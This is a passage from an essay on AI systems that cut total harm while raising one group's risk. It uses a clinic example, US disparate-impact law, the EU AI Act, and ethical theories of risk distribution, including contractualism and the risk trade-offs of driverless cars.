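where c is the cost of training another model and b is the value of reducing the gap by one unit. If training costs £500 and the company values a reduction of one percentage point at £10,000, it should stop once it expects the next model to narrow the gap by no more than 0.05 points. Nobody can observe the expected reduction directly, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability. The company could show this to a court as evidence of a reasonable search.

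On public credit and housing data, the gain from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than ten. These results suggest that a search may not need many models, but they apply only to repeating the same training procedure. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) observes that most searches stay within one family of models, and recommends comparing several families first.

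The winning model also needs to be tested on new data, because it may have won by chance. If 60 models all left group B's rate at 20 per 1,000, and the clinic tested each on a different 920 members of the group, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 10 per 1,000. Because Hays and colleagues measure the gap in selection rates, a model could also win by levelling down, which means lowering the favoured group's rate without raising the other group's.

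### Less discriminatory alternatives in American law

American discrimination law involves a similar search. A rule has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance and both excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers.

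The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps that disparate-impact claims now follow under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer shows this, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

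The usual first screen is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants has a ratio of 70%, so it fails the screen.

The rule compares groups with each other, not with their own baselines, so it can't detect a risk shift. A new hiring system that raised group A's selection rate from 30% to 40% and lowered group B's from 40% to 33% would pass with a ratio of 82.5%. A system that raised A's rate from 20% to 40% and B's from 10% to 30% would fail at 75%, even though B's rate had tripled.

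A hiring system with the same trade-off as System Y might not count as a less discriminatory alternative. Liu and colleagues define one as an algorithm that is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better on at least one of these measures. Y fails because group A does worse under Y than under X. The Office of Legal Counsel likewise requires an alternative to serve the employer's goals equally well, including on cost. Under that reading, employers have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative only if it doesn't raise their costs or set back their other goals.

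Other officials have been less strict. Hays and colleagues report that the federal housing department said in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some extra cost would not by itself rule out an alternative. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that no purely quantitative definition will work and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness. A court would then have to decide whether a loss like the clinic's 800 cases was reasonable.

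### The federal retreat and the states

In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact claims lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate impact from its credit discrimination rules, effective 21 July 2026, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

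In an opinion issued on 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, concluded that the guidelines used by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. One of its examples is New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters scored higher than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination. The opinion would let employers defend any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose.

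The worry about race-based decisions is a reasonable objection to punishing employers for a disparity alone, but a weaker reason to stop collecting the data. In July 2026, the EEOC voted to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. The agency argues that the data are unnecessary for enforcement and that the burden of the reports outweighs their benefits (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

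The EEOC also plans to stop requiring employers to keep records that allow analysis of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). This less prominent proposal could matter more for detecting risk shifts, because without such records nobody could calculate how a new hiring system had changed each group's selection rate. The agenda scheduled withdrawal of the 1978 guidelines themselves for November 2026, with effect from January 2027.

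Title VII has not changed, and workers and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims. The June opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. California, Minnesota, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York City are among the places that require employers to report some demographic data, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements*.

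New York City also requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. Auditors compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable ratios but excludes the groups whose losses are easiest to miss in a total.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies and public bodies to consider vulnerable groups before they use certain systems. Since 2 February 2025, it has also banned AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm.

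Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private companies such as lenders that score borrowers, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must state which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harms those groups risk, and how the organisation will respond if those harms occur.

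The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring, credit and public benefits. The date that applies to a given organisation depends on the outcome of that proposal.

Raman and colleagues criticise the Act's criteria for high-risk systems for emphasising health and safety over bias and inequity. For risk shifts, a bigger weakness is that Article 27 does not require organisations to measure a baseline for each group or look for alternatives. An organisation could describe the risk to a group accurately, plan how to handle complaints and still adopt a system like X without looking for Y. The Act has no general rule against increasing a group's risk, whereas Britain's draft principles for driverless cars would at least rule out a disproportionate increase.

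## Weighing harm to a group against the net benefit

Suppose the clinic has looked for a system like Y and found none, so it must choose between System X and its doctors. X would prevent 4,500 cases in group A and add 600 in group B. The main rules for such decisions lead to different choices.

| Rule | Verdict on System X |
|---|---|
| Lowest total harm | Accept, because cases fall from 11,000 to 7,100 |
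| Winners could compensate losers | Accept |
| Winners do compensate losers | Accept, if money can make up for the illness |
| Each person's own benefit must outweigh their own risk | Reject, unless group B gains in some other way |
| No-worsening rule | Reject, because group B's rate rises |
| Priority to the worse off | Accept, unless a case in B counts more than 7.5 times as much as one in A |
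| Worst-off group first | Reject, because the worst rate rises from 20 to 26 per 1,000 |

### Adding up the harm

The total rule depends on two premises: that a case of the illness is equally bad whoever has it, and that preventing a case in one person can make up for causing one in another. If both are true, X is better by 3,900 cases, and it doesn't matter who belongs to which group.

Critics reject the second premise because it allows a few people to be harmed for the benefit of many. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that when two people in a room have toothache, nobody suffers the combined pain. The total rule can also concentrate danger on one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of being killed with exposing 100 people to a 1% chance each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so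 the rule favors exposing the one person.

Defenders of X can reply that without it, 4,500 more people in group A would have the same illness, and each of them is as separate a person as anyone in group B. Lewis's point is most persuasive when the harms differ greatly in size, as in Rüger's example of letting a woman die to spare other people mild headaches. At the clinic, both groups face the same illness, so someone who refuses to trade a life for any number of headaches could still accept X. The case for X would be much weaker if it spared group A a mild illness and caused deaths in group B.

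### Compensating the losers

Economists often use the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose avoiding a case is worth £20,000 to anyone. Group A then gains £90 million from X and group B loses £12 million. Group A could cover B's loss for about £13 per member, so X passes.

The test doesn't require anyone to pay compensation, so the people harmed may receive none. Its defenders argue that gains and losses even out over many decisions, so nearly everyone ends up ahead. That is plausible if different people lose each time, but not for people who already carry a cumulative burden and lose repeatedly.

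If the clinic does pay, it has to decide whether to pay before or after any harm occurs. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, and compensating for the injury would take $500,000. Paying everyone 50 cents beforehand costs $5 million. Paying $500,000 to each person who gets hurt costs the same on average. Anyone who cares only about the expected value of their prospects has no reason to prefer the second scheme. But Endörfer argues that it would be callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm that the 50 cents was full compensation.

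One reply is that people fear being injured and left without help, so they would insist on payment after an injury. Endörfer answers that a slightly larger payment beforehand would outweigh such a small fear. Another reply is that we have a general duty to help the injured. But if that duty covers only emergency care, the farmer is still much worse off than he needs to be.

The clinic could pay each member of group B £120 beforehand, or wait and pay the people X harms. The second option is fairer but harder, because nobody can tell which 600 of the 2,600 people who fall ill would have stayed well without X. Sharing £12 million among all 2,600 gives each about £4,600, less than a quarter of the loss. Paying them all in full would cost £52 million, or about £58 per member of group A. X is worth £100 to the average member of A, so the gains would cover this. The philosopher Robert Nozick defined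 full compensation as leaving someone no worse off than they would otherwise have been, which no payment can do if the illness is fatal.

### Weighing each person's own risks and benefits

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls the total approach collectivist weighing and contrasts it with individualist weighing, which is standard in the ethical review of clinical trials. Under individualist weighing, a benefit to one person cannot justify a risk to another, so everyone exposed to a risk must expect to gain more than they lose. X fails this test because it adds 6 cases per 1,000 in group B and gives that group no benefit.

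The individualist test differs from the no-worsening rule because it counts benefits of every kind. If X also shortened waiting times so much that patients in group B reasonably preferred it despite the extra risk, X would pass this test but still break the no-worsening rule.

Individualist weighing would forbid many ordinary activities if it were applied to everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if everyone had a veto over risks from others, any resident could stop anyone else from driving in the town. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, similarly criticizes attempts to avoid adding up harms. She concludes that many of the proposed principles add them up under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to everyday risks.

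Hansson answers by treating risks as an exchange. I may endanger you slightly by driving if you may do the same to me. A risk is then acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Group B might accept X, for example, if the clinic's other AI systems reduced the group's risk by more than 6 per 1,000. An evaluator would have to measure those benefits, because otherwise someone could excuse any harm to B by citing benefits the group never receives.

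### Refusing to make any group worse off

The no-worsening rule assumes that the duty not to harm people comes before the duty to help them, and that a group is harmed once it is worse off than its baseline. A European Commission expert group adopted a version of the rule in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which says that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. Under this version, cleaner air or less congestion cannot make up for an increase in risk, and each new model or software update has to meet the requirement separately.

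The obvious objection to the rule is that the clinic would let 4,500 people in group A fall ill to spare 600 in group B. The rule would even reject a system that prevented all 9,000 cases in A and added one in B. Supporters can say that a strict rule forces developers to look for a better design instead of leaving B to bear the harm. That is a good reason to announce the rule before development starts, but it doesn't help a clinic that has already looked for a better design and found none.

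The rule also protects whichever arrangement came first, even if it was unfair. Suppose group A's rate is low because it has always received most of the check-ups. Moving some of them to group B would raise A's rate, so the rule would forbid it. Similarly, if the clinic already used X, the rule would forbid going back to its doctors, because that would raise A's rate from 5 to 10 per 1,000.

A supporter of the rule could set the baseline at the level of safety each group is owed instead of the level it has now. But someone would then have to decide what each group is owed, and the rule was meant to avoid that kind of dispute. The European report suggests a smaller change, in which cars could give cyclists more space if cyclists suffer more than their share of harm, provided that total harm to other road users doesn't rise above its present level. Policymakers could then direct the benefits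 of automation to cyclists, but couldn't make anyone else less safe to protect them.

### Putting the worse off first

The priority rule says that preventing a harm matters more the worse off the person is. Its result depends on the equity weight, and with any fixed weight, benefits to enough other people can outweigh the harm to the worse-off group. With a weight of 10, the clinic would reject X because 600 cases in B would count as 6,000. If group A had 1.3 million members instead of 900,000, X would prevent 6,500 cases there and the same rule would accept it, although nothing would have changed for group B. Supporters of the rule can accept this, since most people think that the number of people who benefit should matter at some point.

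It is less clear who the worse off are. Before anyone falls ill, members of group B are worse off because their risk is twice as high. But once people have the illness, a patient from group A may be as badly off as one from group B. Someone who gives priority according to how people end up would count the two cases equally and so accept X, unless group B's patients were also poorer or frailer.

Protecting the worst-off group first removes the need for a weight. John Rawls argued that people would choose social arrangements this way if they didn't know their own place in society or the odds of having any particular place. Under this rule, the clinic would reject X even if X added only one case in group B. It would also accept a system that lowered B's rate from 20 to 19.9 per 1,000 and raised A's from 10 to 19, adding 8,100 cases in A to prevent 10 in B. Followers of Rawls can reply that he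 was describing the basic institutions of a society, not every decision within it. That may answer the objection to his theory, but the clinic would still need another rule.

### When nobody knows their group

John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment before Rawls but assumed that people know the odds. Someone with a 10% chance of belonging to group B would choose X, because their risk of illness would be 0.71% with X and 1.1% without AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that such imagined ignorance helps with actual risks, because people's real uncertainty is of a different kind. A patient in group B usually knows their group and has no reason to accept a bargain that depends on not knowing it.

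Sometimes, though, people move between groups. Suppose group B is everyone over 75, the rates are annual, and a typical person spends nine years in group A for each year in group B. Over those ten years, X would prevent 45 cases per 1,000 people and add 6. Young patients could accept X in their own interest, although patients already over 75 would face only the added risk. This argument doesn't apply to ethnic groups, because people don't move between them.

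### Risk beforehand or harm afterwards

The timing of the judgement matters most in contractualism, a theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed. It says that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Only individuals' own reasons count, so people with small complaints cannot add them together. Rejecting a principle is unreasonable if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Contractualists look for the strongest individual complaint against each option and choose the option where that complaint is weakest.

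Some contractualists measure complaints *ex ante*, or beforehand, by multiplying the size of a harm by the person's chance of suffering it. Others measure them *ex post*, or afterwards, by counting the full harm to whoever can be expected to suffer it, even if nobody yet knows who that will be. Scanlon originally took the second view but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015).

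Rüger sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. The second gives every child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. The third cures 999,000 children and leaves 1,000 identified children to die. Judged by each child's prospects beforehand, the second vaccine is better than the first, so a parent choosing between them would pick the second. The third is the worst by this standard, because the 1,000 identified children would be certain to die. Judged by outcomes, the first is best, because about 1,000 children would die with either of the others.

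Applied to the clinic, the two views give opposite verdicts. Beforehand, each member of group B can complain that X adds 6 per 1,000 to their risk. If the clinic refuses X, each member of group A can complain of missing a reduction of 5 per 1,000. The larger complaint is B's, so the *ex ante* view rejects X, though only just. Afterwards, there are people with the same serious illness on both sides. Scanlon lets numbers break such ties, so the *ex post* view accepts X because more people avoid the illness. (Some contractualists dispute the tie-break.)

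The *ex post* view is the one critics usually accuse of forbidding too much. With air travel, it compares a severe injury with missed journeys, and the injury is always the larger burden. Endörfer argues that the view becomes much less strict if victims receive full compensation, since the injury is then no longer the largest burden. The people X harms could also demand compensation, and they might reasonably reject X without it but accept X with it.

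The *ex ante* view is harder to defend when many people are at risk. In another of Frick's examples, a mine can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or use the money to cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. Jones faces certain death, so his complaint is stronger than anyone else's and the view favors rescuing him, even though this means two more expected deaths later. With 1,000 other miners, it means 20 more, and Frick concedes that his theory must then be supplemented with other principles. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, also finds a tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, and doubts that the *ex ante* view can provide a complete ethics of risk. In the clinic example, the *ex ante* view would rule out X even if group A had nine million members.

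Rüger raises a different problem with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either shoot the one in the weakest box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive with a slight permanent disfigurement. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weakest one. On Rüger's figures, sacrificing that person gives every hostage an expected wellbeing of 9.62 out of 10, against 9.52 otherwise, so the *ex ante* view favors letting that person die. Rüger sees no reason why it should matter morally whether the boxes are opaque.

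If the clinic deleted its record of who belongs to group B, everyone's estimated risk under X would fall from 1.1% to 0.71%, and the *ex ante* objection would disappear, even though the same people would still fall ill. Frick's theory offers some protection, because under it ignorance is an excuse only when finding out would take more effort or money than we can reasonably expect. Better records can also strengthen the objection. If they showed that all 600 extra cases would come from 2,000 patients with one particular condition, each of those patients would face an added risk of 30 percentage points.

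### What changes the verdict

The clinic can defend a harm more easily if X fails to prevent it than if X causes it. X would cause the harm if it recommended a drug that made members of group B ill. If it instead moved 24,000 check-ups from B to A, the illnesses would arise on their own and the clinic would miss them. When there are too few check-ups for everyone, some illnesses will go undetected under any plan, and there is a case for using the check-ups where they prevent the most harm. But B's patients would otherwise have received these check-ups, so the clinic would be withdrawing help, which is harder to justify than never offering it. Even this limited defence doesn't apply to a driverless car that passes too close to cyclists, because the car itself creates the danger.

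The reason for the harm can matter too. Endörfer imagines someone who points a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at other people's legs, pulls the trigger and then pays for the damage. Even full payment would not make this acceptable. Contractualists say the same of stigmatising and discriminatory conduct. So if X's designers neglected group B because they cared less about B's illnesses, compensation wouldn't make the neglect acceptable.

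Under some rules, whether X is acceptable depends on group B's starting rate. Suppose B had begun at 3 cases per 1,000 and risen to 9, while A still fell from 10 to 5. The net gain would again be 3,900 cases. X would now be acceptable under the rules that favour the worse off, because A would be the group in greater need and the worst rate would fall from 10 to 9. X would still be unacceptable under the no-worsening rule, individualist weighing and the *ex ante* view.

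A patient in group B who gave real consent, understanding the figures and choosing X over a doctor, would have little ground to complain about the risk. Most AI systems don't offer that choice, and asking everyone for permission gives each person a veto.

Reversible harm is easier to accept because treatment and money together may restore the person's position. If X delays a diagnosis by a month and the patient recovers, full compensation is possible. The clinic can also reverse its decision to use X. If the 600 extra cases were spread evenly over a year and each became apparent immediately, stopping X after three months would limit them to 150. The option to stop helps little with a disease such as cancer, where the harm from a missed diagnosis may not appear for years.

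### Sharing the road

These considerations arise together on the roads, because driverless cars will spend years among human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey argues that carmakers should spread the risks of the road as equally as possible unless there is a compelling reason not to. His main worry is that the first private driverless cars will probably be expensive, so cars that always put their occupants first would shift danger from richer people onto those who can't afford one.

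In one of his examples, a bus on a cliff road swerves into the path of a driverless car. If the car stays in its lane, there is about a 90% chance that the bus will go over the cliff, killing all 31 people on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its only occupant has a 10% risk of dying and the bus will almost certainly be safe. A car that always protected its occupant would stay in its lane, while one that minimised total harm or shared risk fairly would drive into the wall.

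Berkey thinks the two aims usually coincide, because nobody knows beforehand which vehicle they will be in when such a conflict occurs. An exception is someone who regularly drives a dangerous road in only one direction. Group B is in a similar position at the clinic, since it is always the group made worse off.

When the aims conflict, Berkey gives priority to reducing total harm, and generally does so even if some people's risk rises. This avoids levelling down. But a clinic that applied the same priority to its patients would accept X, and would choose X over Y if both were available, because X results in 800 fewer cases. A principle of fair distribution would then not protect group B.

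Berkey does make an exception that favours people outside cars. People who travel by car choose to impose serious risks on others, whereas pedestrians endanger nobody by using the road and cyclists endanger others only slightly. It may therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants. This is a good argument for protecting cyclists, but it doesn't apply to group B, because group A's patients don't endanger group B's by visiting the clinic.

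Berkey considers the objection that nobody could complain about driverless cars that favour their occupants if those cars made everyone safer than today. He agrees that this would be better than no change, but he doubts that those are the only options. If buyers understood how much safer driverless cars were, they should be willing to buy ones that treat others fairly. He also thinks it would be wrong for any company to be the first to sell cars that favour their occupants, but that once one does, it would probably be acceptable for its competitors to follow, because holding back would no longer protect anyone. Voluntary restraint is therefore fragile, and Berkey would prefer a legal requirement.

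### What "disproportionate" could mean

Britain's draft safety principle for driverless cars rules out a "disproportionate" increase in any group's risk. This could be a compromise between judging a system only by total risk and rejecting any system that raises a group's risk, but the principle would have to specify what the increase is compared with. At least five comparisons are possible, and the clinic's figures show that the result depends heavily on which one is used.

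| Compare the group's increase with | Result for System X |
|---|---|
| Its own baseline | Up 30% |
| Its share of exposure | B has 10% of patients, and its share of cases rises from 18% to 37% |
| The total benefit to others | 7.5 cases prevented for each one added |
| The benefit per person to others | A rise of 6 per 1,000 against a fall of 5 |
| What the gain requires | Proportionate only if no other system could achieve it with less harm |

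A cap on the percentage increase is simple, but it allows the largest absolute increases for people already in the most danger. With a cap of 10%, group B could have 2 more cases per 1,000, while group A could have only 1 more.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* uses the second comparison to identify road users who suffer more than their share of harm. If cyclists account for 5% of the time people spend on the road and 15% of the deaths, their share of harm is three times their share of exposure. The comparison is a sensible way to decide who needs more protection, but it is a poor test of whether a new system has made anyone less safe, because group B's share of cases rises even under System Y.

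Comparing the increase with the total benefit gives small groups almost no protection. If group B had 10,000 members instead of 100,000 and A stayed the same size, the same rise in risk would add 60 cases, and X would prevent 75 cases for each one it added. The increase would look ten times more proportionate, even though each member of B would face the same risk.

The comparison per person avoids this, and it is close to the *ex ante* contractualist test. X fails it by 6 to 5, while a version that added 4 cases per 1,000 in group B would pass. The test works poorly when a benefit is spread thinly over many people. A system that cut risk by 0.1 per 1,000 in a country of 60 million would prevent 6,000 cases, but it would fail the test if it caused 10 extra cases by raising the risk of 10,000 people by 1 per 1,000.

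The last comparison has the broadest support, since even someone who cares only about totals has no reason to want harm that achieves nothing, but it doesn't help when X is the only option. The most defensible rule would therefore start with whether the harm is necessary and then compare gains and losses per person, with an exception for very large differences in the number of people harmed. Fatal or permanent harm would need a stricter limit, and anyone else harmed should receive compensation. Regulators would still have to choose the thresholds, but they could publish them before seeing any company's results.

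The British government would have to apply such a rule at two stages. According to the Department for Transport, ministers will use the principles to decide whether to authorise a vehicle, and again each year to assess how the cars have performed. The first decision concerns expected risk, which the department wants to judge by how a car behaves, and that could include how much room it leaves a cyclist. The annual assessment can draw on actual injuries. A car could pass the first test and fail the second, so the rule should also set how large a measured increase in injuries would lead the government to restrict or withdraw the authorisation.
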